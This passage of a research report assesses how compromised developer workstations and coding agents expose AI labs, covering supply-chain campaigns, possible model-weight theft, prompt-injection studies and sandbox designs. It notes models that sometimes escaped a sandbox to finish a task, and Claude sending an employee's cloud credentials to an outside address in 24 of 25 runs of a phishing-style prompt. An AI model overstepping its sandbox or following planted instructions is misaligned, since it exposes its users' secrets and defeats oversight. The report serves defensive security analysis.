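None of the firms reported an attacker slowly copying out a file the size of a frontier model. Australian investigators estimate that TeamPCP's entire campaign compromised more than 1,000 organizations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and took at least 300 gigabytes of data (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). That averages about 500 credentials but only 0.3 gigabytes per organization. One set of multi-terabyte weights would be several times larger than the campaign's estimated minimum total. The group has therefore shown that it can steal credentials and code on a large scale, but not that it could get a frontier model past an egress limit.

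### Why the cases cannot give a rate

In all seven cases in the table, the attacker got from one machine to something valuable. This doesn't show that *q* is close to one, because software firms, like AI companies, disclose the breaches that matter and rarely report a compromised laptop that led nowhere. Facebook and Apple reported such compromises in 2013, but they are unusual.

Suppose that a share *s* of compromised machines leads to serious harm, that firms publish a share *a* of the serious cases, and that they publish a share *b* of the harmless ones. The share of published cases that are serious is then

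*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If firms publish 60 percent of serious cases and 0.2 percent of harmless ones, and only 2 percent of compromises are serious, about 86 percent of the published cases will still be serious. If 20 percent of compromises are serious, the figure is about 99 percent. Seven published cases can't distinguish between the two, even though the underlying risk differs by a factor of ten. (These are all invented numbers, and nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*.)

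Even the firms involved have trouble counting victims. Microsoft's marketplace recorded 28 installations of the infected Nx Console, while Nx's data show about 6,000 activations. Hsu points out that these measure different things and that Microsoft's count may omit automatic updates, but Nx could not fully explain the gap. Estimates for the whole campaign also differ. Krebs cites an analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, which found that the attack on LiteLLM alone took secrets from more than 2,500 organizations, well above the police's minimum for all of TeamPCP's attacks. On either count, very few victims have published an account as detailed as Nx's.

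The public record also leaves out serious cases. CrowdSec learned of its loss because someone posted the code, and Grafana Labs because the thieves asked for money. A state that stole algorithmic insights for its own laboratories would do neither. Microsoft said in 2013 that the campaign that hit Facebook and Apple had infected a small number of its computers, and that it had no evidence of harm to customer data. In 2017, Reuters reported, citing five former employees, that the hackers had also got into Microsoft's secret database of unfixed flaws in its own software.

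First accounts also tend to understate the damage. LastPass initially disclosed only the compromise of a developer's machine. On September 17, CrowdSec (2026) wrote that the leak included no client data or names. A day later it reported that the code contained the email addresses of 83 users and details of 51 potential investors. The mistake seems honest, since CrowdSec had known about the leak for only a day, but it is a reason to treat any company's early assurances as provisional. GitHub has promised a fuller report when its investigation ends.

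A better estimate of *q* would require a record of every compromised machine, including those that led to no harm. Even then, a single lab would struggle to learn much from its own history. If *n* machines have been compromised independently and none has led to a theft, then by a standard rule of thumb the 95 percent upper confidence limit on *q* is about 3/*n*. To show that *q* is below the earlier figure of one in 200, a lab would need about 600 compromises without a theft, which would take 200 years at three a year. Labs could learn faster by pooling their records, or by giving a team of friendly hackers control of an ordinary researcher's laptop and measuring how far they get.

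## What happened when developers' machines at AI companies were hit

The TanStack attack of May 11, 2026 infected employees' computers at two companies that build AI models, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Both companies have published accounts of the attack, and neither reported losing model weights. These accounts are the closest public evidence of the harm a compromised workstation can do to an AI company. But they cover only three known devices, all infected in one campaign that hit anyone who installed a malicious package.

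### Two devices at OpenAI

OpenAI published its account on May 13, two days after the attack. Malicious code infected two employees' devices and then got into a "limited subset" of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said it had confirmed that the attackers took some credentials from the repositories but no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

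OpenAI didn't disclose how many repositories the attackers reached, what the credentials gave access to, or what jobs the two employees did. TanStack's libraries are for building websites, so the two may have been product engineers, but researchers build web pages too, as McLaughlin did to explore a training dataset.

The repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. This is probably the most important detail in the account, since a company would normally keep such certificates with its build pipeline, out of reach of staff laptops. OpenAI had already replaced its Mac certificate that spring, after the Axios incident. The TanStack attack exposed what was presumably the replacement, this time through employees' devices, three days after the date set for revoking the old certificate.

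OpenAI replaced the certificates again and gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps. It found no malicious software signed in its name and no unauthorized changes to its published apps. It also isolated the affected systems, ended the employees' login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code, and hired an outside forensics firm. OpenAI responded much faster than most of the software firms did. However, an account written after two days can be wrong, as CrowdSec's first one was.

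The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* describes the company as carefully distinguishing its corporate engineering systems, where the breach happened, from its products. That distinction matters to customers, but it leaves out the research clusters that hold unreleased models. OpenAI's only assurance about those clusters is its broader statement that it found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property.

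### Protections that had not arrived

OpenAI admitted that it already had a fix for this kind of attack but had not yet applied it to the two devices. After the Axios incident, it had sped up the phased introduction of settings that delay the installation of new packages, along with software that checks where packages come from. OpenAI said the settings would have prevented the download.

About six weeks had passed since the Axios attack, which isn't long for changing thousands of machines, but a partial rollout protects a company less than it seems to. If, hypothetically, ten employees' machines tried to install the infected package, and a share *c* of the company's machines had the new settings, the chance that all ten were protected would be *c*^10.

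| Share of machines with the settings | Chance that all ten are protected | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A company that had protected 95 percent of its machines would still have a 40 percent chance of at least one infection. The rollout reduces the number of infected machines in proportion to the share of machines protected, and the settings may have protected other devices at OpenAI. OpenAI hasn't said how far along its rollout was.

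The order of a rollout also matters, because a company can start with the machines whose users have the most access. Two people could open repositories containing signing certificates for all of OpenAI's platforms, so their machines seem to have been good candidates for the first phase.

### Mistral's poisoned libraries

At Mistral, the French company whose model leaked in January 2024, the attack did its most visible damage to people outside the company. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that an automated worm led to the release of malicious versions of the company's public libraries, which customers use to connect their programs to its models. The first appeared less than four hours after the infected TanStack packages.

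Mistral's investigation found that "an affected developer device was involved". The device's user could presumably release software to others, which would put the device in the small share of machines represented by *f* in the earlier formula for how such a campaign sustains itself.

Nine of the ten malicious versions were for JavaScript and didn't work because the attackers had left out a file the code needed. The tenth, for Python, worked and collected credentials from Linux machines, so it probably threatened customers' servers and build pipelines more than their laptops. Mistral advised anyone who had installed it to replace every secret accessible from that machine. The malicious versions were available for about three hours.

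Mistral reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and closed its investigation on May 14. If that is right, the attackers distributed malicious code to Mistral's customers under Mistral's name without breaking into the servers that run its models.

### The disputed 450 repositories

An account using TeamPCP's name then offered Mistral's internal code for sale on a hacking forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the seller claimed to have around 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes, covering how models are trained, fine-tuned, tested and run, as well as future projects. The seller asked $25,000 from a single buyer and threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week.

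Mistral's advisory doesn't mention a theft of code, as Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* pointed out at the time. Mistral later confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The company said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

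| Claim | Who made it | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers infected a developer's device and tampered with public libraries | Mistral | Mistral's own admission, with dates and version numbers |
| They compromised a system for managing code | Mistral | Mistral's statement to the press |
| They took about 450 repositories, or 5 GB | The seller | 24 plausible repository names, but no sample files |
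| The code covers training and future projects | The seller | Some of the names fit |
| Core code and research environments were unaffected | Mistral | Mistral's word |

Mistral's two admissions are the most reliable claims here because they were embarrassing to make. The seller's list of repository names is limited evidence of copying, since someone with a stolen credential might be able to see the names without copying the repositories. The two sides' accounts are still compatible, because Mistral didn't define "core", and a company could easily have 450 repositories that it doesn't regard as core but that a competitor could learn from.

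The $25,000 price, about $56 a repository, may be less than the code was worth, because a thief has few possible buyers and may not understand what they have taken. TeamPCP's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had made about $20,000 in total from the group, though he also claimed to have stopped taking part in its attacks in March. Someone used to such sums could see $25,000 as a good price even for valuable code.

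Even if the seller was telling the truth, the archive can't have contained a large model. At two bytes per parameter, 5 gigabytes is enough for 2.5 billion parameters, while the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 had 70 billion.

The code came up for sale again on September 17, and Mistral denied any intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The material reportedly closely resembled the code leaked in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it did, Mistral was probably right that nobody had broken in again, but the resemblance also makes it more likely that the thieves did take code in May.

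By June, Mistral AI's *Security advisories* listed only two incidents for 2026, and neither was a theft of code. However, Mistral uses that list for events that may require customers to act, and a theft of internal code might not require that.

### Other companies and other routes

The most serious known loss of research knowledge at OpenAI happened in early 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public. Outsiders still don't know whether the hacker began by breaking into an employee's computer.

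Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have disclosed any case of an outsider taking over an employee's device. The best-known incidents at Anthropic and Google happened in other ways. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through an outside vendor (Davies 2026, Euronews). They were able to use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights.

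At Google, Linwei Ding used his legitimate access, so anti-malware software would not have stopped him. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* reports that prosecutors said he had asked a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building.

Meta, then Facebook, disclosed infected laptops in 2013, long before it was training frontier models. Today Meta, xAI or a Chinese lab would have little reason to disclose an infected laptop unless it needed its users to act, as OpenAI and Mistral did in May 2026. OpenAI didn't need its users to act after its 2023 incident, which took more than a year to become public.

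OpenAI's code was also exposed through its user forum, without an infected laptop. In June 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, broke into the forum with help from Anthropic's Claude. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that they used a flaw in the forum's software for which a fix had existed for about a year. They then found a configuration mistake in the system that manages employees' logins, and took over one employee's account to see how far the problem went. That account had access to OpenAI's internal GitHub repositories, which the Wall Street Journal's sources said contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the researchers' report.

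The researchers' first attempt, built with Claude Opus 4.8, failed against one of the forum's protections. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way around that protection.

The June break-in suggests that OpenAI's good outcome in May owed more to luck than it had seemed. A single employee's account gave the attackers in June access to valuable research code. The two devices infected in May might have done the same if they had belonged to different people, or if the attackers had wanted code more than credentials. The June break-in also shows that an attacker can get an employee's access without compromising the employee's computer.

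### How the cases fit the three views

People who call the workstation the weakest link can point to how little effort the attacks took. The attackers didn't have to choose OpenAI or Mistral as targets, study their staff or write a convincing email. OpenAI was hit even though it was already introducing a fix after a very similar recent attack on its pipeline. The attackers also quickly reached valuable assets, including credentials, signing certificates and, at Mistral, the ability to release software.

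The cases provide less evidence about the barriers around the weights. Both companies reported that their most sensitive systems were unaffected, which is consistent with those barriers working. But neither described an attempt to get past two-party control or an egress limit. The attackers may have gone no further than what the infected machines could already access, in which case the barriers were never tested.

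There is also good evidence for the view that other entry points matter more than developers' machines. The campaign got into OpenAI and Mistral through a weakness in TanStack's build pipeline, and Hacktron got into OpenAI through a forum. Both routes into OpenAI used an employee's permissions. Removing the signing certificates from ordinary repositories would have helped against either kind of attacker, whereas a perfectly secure laptop would have stopped only the TanStack attack.

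### The missing weight theft

No public case shows anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through an employee's workstation. But Google has reported thefts of other proprietary models, as well as prompts, code and research, from organizations in healthcare, government, media and technology, according to SecurityBrief US. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* attributes such thefts to both state-aligned groups and criminals after money. A hospital's model is probably much smaller than a frontier model and less well guarded, so these thefts are better evidence that attackers want models than that anyone could steal one from a leading lab.

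TeamPCP isn't known to have been looking for weights. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the group's contest in May scored entrants by downloads of the packages they had compromised, which rewards reaching as many machines as possible. Google calls the group UNC6780, according to SiliconANGLE. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that it collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The group also extorted some of its victims, according to an FBI advisory cited by Reuters reporter AJ Vicens.

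At the press conference on the August arrests, Australian police similarly listed selling access, taking data and demanding ransoms as ways the group could have used its access (transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). Police had also seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished reviewing it. Many frontier models would fit in that space, but nothing suggests the data includes one, and most of it could be ordinary files.

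A short calculation shows how little the absence of a known theft can reveal when the attackers may not have wanted the weights. Let *k* be the number of compromised devices, *w* the chance that an attacker tries for the weights, *q* the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and *a* the chance that the public finds out about a success. If the devices are independent,

P(no publicly known theft) = (1 − *wqa*)^*k*

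For the three devices from May, assuming that *w* is 10 percent and *a* is 50 percent, the chance of no known theft is 93 percent if a lab's barriers are weak (*q* is 50 percent) and 99.9 percent if they are strong (*q* is 0.5 percent). The absence of known theft should therefore raise the estimated chance of strong barriers only to 52 percent for someone who initially thought weak and strong ones equally likely.

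If all three devices had fallen to attackers who wanted the weights, the same person should move to about 70 percent. That would be worth knowing, but it would still leave a lot of doubt. (The real evidence is weaker than either figure suggests, because all three infections came from one campaign and so aren't independent.)

The absence of any known theft of a frontier model is some evidence that thieves who want money didn't get one. Someone selling 5 gigabytes of Mistral's code for $25,000 would presumably have advertised a frontier model if they had one. Such a group could still sell a working login, but OpenAI says it replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories. A buyer would have had only a few days to use them, unless OpenAI missed one, as Grafana Labs did.

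A state that wanted a model's weights for its own use would keep the theft quiet, and would probably avoid the kind of malware that security firms find within hours. If a state had stolen weights in the summer of 2026, the public could easily still not know in December.

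## Whether coding agents widen the exposure

The coding agents on many researchers' laptops can run a long series of commands while the researcher does something else. If outsiders can steer these agents through text the agents read, the workstation is a bigger security risk than when only people used it.

Coding agents could raise *p*, the chance that an attacker compromises a given machine, or *q*, the chance that a compromised machine leads to the weights. They could also change both very little and mainly help attackers work faster. The evidence is strongest for an increase in *p*, but most of it comes from researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks with real victims, and in several of those attacks the agent played only a small part.

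### Why an agent is different from a library

Coding agents add a risk from text. If an attacker plants a sentence in a web page, a bug report or a project's instructions, an agent that reads it can be led to run a command. Such text could do little harm to a laptop when only people read it. Malicious software was already a risk, because researchers ran strangers' software long before they had agents, and a malicious library has the user's permissions just as an agent does. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the risk from text to the tools' practice of sending the model the developer's request, the project's files and any outside data in one stream, with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and everything else.

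The damage then depends on what the agent can reach. An agent on a personal laptop can use the laptop owner's login credentials (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, 2026). Some companies deliberately give agents a lot of access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive.

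One safeguard is to have a person approve each command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic thinks they paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

The 93 percent figure by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 93 percent. Anthropic's more telling finding is that experienced users let the agent proceed without asking permission about twice as often as new users do. They also interrupt it more often, so they seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. That works only if they can spot trouble in time, which is harder when commands are more complicated or one person runs several agents.

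Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to allow everything, because approving each step removes most of the benefit of having an agent. Checking the finished code instead also takes time. They cite a study of more than 33,000 code changes proposed by agents, which found that proper review, especially for security, took people more effort.

### How often planted instructions work

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of prompt injection in coding tools. They wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from a standard catalog of hackers' methods. They put the attacks in rule files, which developers download to tell an agent how to write code for a project. They gave two popular tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, ordinary tasks in five real codebases and recorded which commands the tools ran. Success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent and differed little between programming languages.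 The attacks also worked with several underlying models.

The test favored the attacker in two ways. The developer had already imported the malicious file, so the results don't show how often that happens. The file was also a rule file, which the tool is supposed to follow, unlike a web page it happens to read. The tools were 2025 versions running models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, that are now well behind the frontier. But removing the agent's ability to run commands didn't fully solve the problem, because the agent could still write malicious code that the developer would later run.

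Newer models seem to resist attacks much better. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 percent of cases when they could try 100 times and adapt. It isn't clear how much of the gap between 0.1 and 84 percent comes from better models rather than a different test.

Even a 0.1 percent chance that an agent follows planted instructions could matter at a large company. If 3,000 researchers' agents read a page with such instructions, and each reacts independently, the chance that at least one follows them is about 95 percent, as with the 3,000 laptops earlier. But the agents may well be copies of one model. If they tend to react alike, all of them would ignore most planted instructions, but hundreds might follow an occasional one.

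Maloyan and Namiot (2026) are more pessimistic in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. They reviewed 78 studies and concluded that attackers who adapt to the best defenses succeed more than 85 percent of the time. For six products that screen text for planted instructions, they list reported attack success rates below 12 percent, which rose to 78 to 93 percent once attackers adapted.

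The review's evidence is weaker than its headline number implies. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments and took their success rates mainly from three sources. They report 42 attack techniques and 18 defenses in the abstract, but 31 and 12 in the body of the paper. Attacks succeeded more than 85 percent of the time against only three of the six screening products. The review still makes a good case against relying on a filter, since it is much easier to stop known attacks than an attacker who can keep trying. Maloyan and Namiot are more hopeful about designs that keep instructions and data apart. One of these, CaMeL, had provable security on 77 percent of the tasks in a standard benchmark.

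Coding tools also have ordinary bugs. Liu and colleagues list more than a dozen published flaws in six products. In several cases, opening a stranger's project ran the attacker's code before any warning appeared. Anthropic received three reports of this kind about Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user to trust a project before reading its settings. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that researchers had found ways for a malicious file to make Amazon's coding tools run certain commands without the user's approval.

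Companies can fix these bugs one by one, but an agent's willingness to help is harder to fix. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, July 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers got Claude Code to run an attack from a project that contained no malicious code. The agent fetched the attack from elsewhere while trying to fix an error, so scanning the project beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

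In February 2026, Anthropic's security team ran an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction for Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

With 24 successes in 25 trials, the true success rate for that prompt is very likely above about 80 percent, though another prompt might do much worse. Claude complied because the request came from its own user, so it didn't look like an attack. Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same instructions would have complied too. That is probably right, but an attacker would still prefer the agent, because it takes seconds and a contractor is more likely to mention the odd request to a colleague.

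### A bug report that led to 4,000 downloads

The clearest case of prompt injection with real victims began on a server, where the developers of Cline, a popular coding agent, used an AI bot to sort bug reports. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by filing a report, and the bot had permission to run commands and change files. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over the bot by putting instructions in a report's title, and that this could give them access to the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline.

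Khan reported the flaw, but Cline didn't act promptly (Willison, 2026). On February 17, 2026, somebody used the stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Cline, which remained available for about eight hours. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent with broad access to the computer it runs on. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected developers may be lower, since build servers also download packages and some people probably installed the release twice.

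The attacker only added OpenClaw, but could have used the same access to publish software that steals credentials from Cline's users.

An attack very similar to this one had worked six months earlier without AI. In August 2025, attackers got into Nx by putting commands in the title of a proposed code change, which an automated check ran by mistake. Strumpflohner (2025) says in *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the incident, that the attackers used this to steal a publishing credential. In both cases, the company had let a program with powerful permissions handle text that anyone could write.

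Attacks like the one on Cline are harder to prevent than attacks like the one on Nx. Nx's check had a specific flaw that programmers know how to remove. Cline could and should have given its bot fewer permissions, but no known fix would make the bot reliably ignore instructions in a bug report. Companies that use agents to process outsiders' text therefore have to assume that someone will eventually take over one of those agents.

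Attackers have tried this on personal computers too. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes a file that the firm Forever Security found in a Downloads folder in October. The file contained instructions meant to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package.

### Tampered extensions and add-ons

Agents usually reach a laptop as a code editor extension or a command-line program, so attackers can tamper with them before anyone installs them. In July 2025, someone added a prompt to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, that would have directed it to delete data, and Amazon published the tampered version in an official release. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs since the extension's launch, though far fewer would have been of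 the tampered version.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed, which let the attacker add malicious code to the project. A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it harmed nobody. The attacker could have used the same access to put ordinary malware in the release. Instructing the agent in English had one advantage, though, because malware scanners may not recognize such instructions as malicious.

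Add-ons give attackers further openings. Skills are files of instructions that teach an agent a particular task, and in the largest public collections anyone with a week-old GitHub account can publish one. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security firm Snyk of 3,984 skills, of which 13.4 percent had critical security problems, including theft of credentials. Ten skills chosen at random would have a 76 percent chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.866^10), though people don't choose skills at random and popular ones are presumably safer. The scan still suggests that skills in these collections get little checking.

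Connectors, which link an agent to services such as a company's chat or code repository, are harder to check than installed software. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote connector can change how it behaves after the user has approved it. Even a trustworthy connector that passes every malware check can bring in untrustworthy text, such as a GitHub project description written by an attacker.

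In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security showed that approving an exact version of an add-on, which is meant to prevent later tampering, did not do so in four major agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI). *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the approved version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Like the package-age rule that failed before the 2026 attack on Nx, the protection was switched on but had no effect. Using a mix of these agents would not have protected a company, because all four had the same weakness.

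### Malware that uses the victim's agent

In August 2025, attackers took Nx's publishing credential and released versions of its packages that stole secrets from developers' computers. The malicious versions also looked for AI tools on each computer and prompted any they found to search for sensitive files. They were available for only four hours, but Nx's packages had about six million installs a week, so the attackers could try this on many computers.

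Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well it worked. Wiz, a cloud security firm, collected data from more than a thousand cases in which the attackers had published a victim's secrets online. About half of victims had at least one AI tool that ran from the command line. Some of the tools had no working account or weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default restrictions on which folders the tool could read blocked almost a quarter of the requests to Google's Gemini. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found about 15 harmless files.

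The agents found files to steal in fewer than a quarter of cases. They found more than 20,000 files, which held fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 such secrets, so ordinary code in the malware leaked about 95 percent of them. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, again without help from the victims' agents.

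This is good evidence that agents added little to the damage in 2025, but weaker evidence about the present, because models have become much better at long tasks. The refusals may have become more reliable too. An attacker can't choose which model the victim has installed or how the victim has set it up, whereas ordinary malware runs much the same way everywhere. But Liu and colleagues saw one possible advantage of using an agent. When an agent's first search for cloud credentials was too slow, it narrowed the search without further instructions. Fixed malware tends to stop when it runs into something its author didn't expect.

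### Stolen keys and old conversations

An agent usually needs a key to use the model that powers it. Nx's attackers used agents to find files containing secrets, and most of the working ones were for AI services and cloud platforms. In June 2026, there were also reports of stolen login tokens for Codex. A stolen key may only let a thief run up a large bill, as with the METR researcher's exposed agent dashboard. But if the same login opens saved sessions or connected services, the thief can read whatever the agent has read.

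Saved sessions were behind the largest of these incidents in late 2026. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies, discovered a breach on October 6. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack on Cursor began with an access key it had issued to Fireworks. The key opened a store of past sessions between Cursor's users and its coding agent, mostly from 2025, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). Some sessions contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

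The attackers used those credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems, where they found another credential. On October 29, they used it to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace (Rojas 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The copy was available for about 11 hours and, according to Cursor's *Security notice*, affected no more than 5,000 users.

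The extension tried to give the attackers permanent access to each computer. On most machines this failed, partly because of mistakes in its code and partly because it lacked administrator rights, but it still sent the attackers some details about each machine. An attacker's programming mistake had also protected Amazon Q's users. Companies can't expect attackers to keep making such mistakes, especially now that they can have an AI check their code.

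CyberSec24 reports Cursor's estimate that the breach exposed sessions from fewer than 0.05 percent of users. But the attackers needed only a few useful credentials, and none of the early steps required access to anyone's laptop. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that two other Fireworks customers, Uber and Notion, also traced breaches to the company. The data exposed at Notion included conversations with its AI assistant. In a second breach at Fireworks, attackers reached its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

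AI companies probably have similar stores of conversations. A researcher's sessions with an agent could contain code, experimental results and the reasoning behind a new training method, organized by task. That would make them an unusually convenient source of algorithmic insights. A company that wants to train future models on the sessions also has a reason to keep them.

| Case | Part that an AI tool played | Known harm | Did the attackers need an agent? |
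|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Attacker added instructions for the agent to delete data | None, because the code failed | No, ordinary malware would have fitted in the same release |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware asked victims' agents to find sensitive files | More than 1,700 users' secrets leaked, few of them through agents | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | A bot followed instructions in a bug report | About 4,000 downloads of an altered release | Yes, for the route they used |
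| Cursor, October 2026 | Stored agent sessions contained credentials | Up to 5,000 users exposed to a malicious extension; some customers' credentials stolen | Only as a source of credentials |

### The case that agents can make laptops safer

Developers ran strangers' code directly on their laptops before they had agents. Anthropic says a typical Claude Code user already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. If an agent does this work in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can use, a malicious package may not be able to reach anything worth stealing.

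Anthropic has tried three designs. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's computer, blocks the network by default, and allows changes only inside the project's folder. It cut approval requests by 84 percent, because most actions inside it are safe enough to run without asking. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and Claude gets a limited token for each session, which the company can cancel separately. In the claude.ai chat app, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment with no access to the user's files. This design is the safest of the three for the user's laptop, but it is also the least useful to someone whose work is stored there.

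Vyskočil and colleagues make a similar argument for their open-source sandbox, Terok. They want agents to work without constant approval, so they treat the agent, its code and everything it reads as untrusted, and put the barrier around all of them. Terok's protection depends on the agent not breaking out of its container, which they assume but do not test. Docker and NVIDIA offer competing sandboxes.

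Whether sandboxes reduce the total risk depends on how much of the work happens inside them. Let *v* be the amount of risky work, such as installing packages, compared with the time before agents. Let *x* be the share of it in a sandbox, and *e* the share of attacks that the sandbox stops. The risk relative to before is then

*R* = *v* × (1 − *xe*)

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for each human day gives *v* = 4.1, if people work as they did before and an agent's day is as risky as a person's. Suppose the sandbox stops 95 percent of attacks. If all the work happens in it, the risk falls to about a fifth of what it was. If only half does, the risk more than doubles. The company has to put about 80 percent of the work in the sandbox just to get back to where it started. (The 95 percent is invented, and agents may install fewer packages per day than people do, or more.)

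Sandboxes also fail. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outsider showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account through that approved connection. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own token. It says that across its products, the well-tested standard components held up and the parts it had built itself broke. Its models have also sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

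A virtual machine also makes it harder for a company to watch its laptops closely, because the security software on the computer can't observe what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's records afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An intruder working through an employee's laptop would therefore be harder to detect during an attack.

For an AI company, the more basic limit is that a sandbox can't block access the agent needs for its work. A researcher's agent may need the code repository, the company's chat and permission to start jobs on the cluster, and anyone who takes over the agent gets the same access. Moving the agent to a remote workspace protects the personal files and passwords on the laptop, but it also puts the agent closer to the model weights if the workspace has better access to the cluster than the laptop does.

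Agents can help defenders by checking code, dependencies and each other's actions. Claude Code now has a mode in which a second model reviews commands before they run. It stops about 83 percent of actions that go further than the user wanted, and blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless commands. That is probably better than a tired person would do. But the 83 percent figure is for overeager agents, and an attacker who writes text to fool one model can try to fool the second too. Vyskočil and colleagues make this objection to all schemes in which one AI watches another, and want people to keep reviewing the code.

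A company that banned coding agents would still face most of the attacks in the public record. LastPass, CircleCI, Safe and OpenAI all lost credentials through employees' computers, and no coding agent is known to have been involved.

### Entry, reach and speed

Agents probably make it more likely that an attacker gets into a given machine. They make it possible to attack a computer through a document, they come with extensions and add-ons that few people check, and the Cline case shows that attackers can exploit this. How much they raise *p* is unknown. Known harm from prompt injection is still small compared with the harm from ordinary poisoned packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's assessment in August 2026 that attackers were only beginning to probe AI-based code systems. Agents could even lower *p* at a company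 that keeps nearly all risky work in good sandboxes.

How much a coding agent extends the reach of a compromise depends more on the access the company gives it than on the agent itself. Agents barely extended the attackers' reach in the Nx attack of 2025, but those agents had access only to what was on the victims' computers. An agent that can search a company's chat channels, like the one D'Oosterlinck described at OpenAI, could collect scattered research ideas for a thief much faster than the thief could alone.

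An agent that reads a company's Slack could also pick up an attack there. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff posted the successful prompt in Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent had picked up the prompt.

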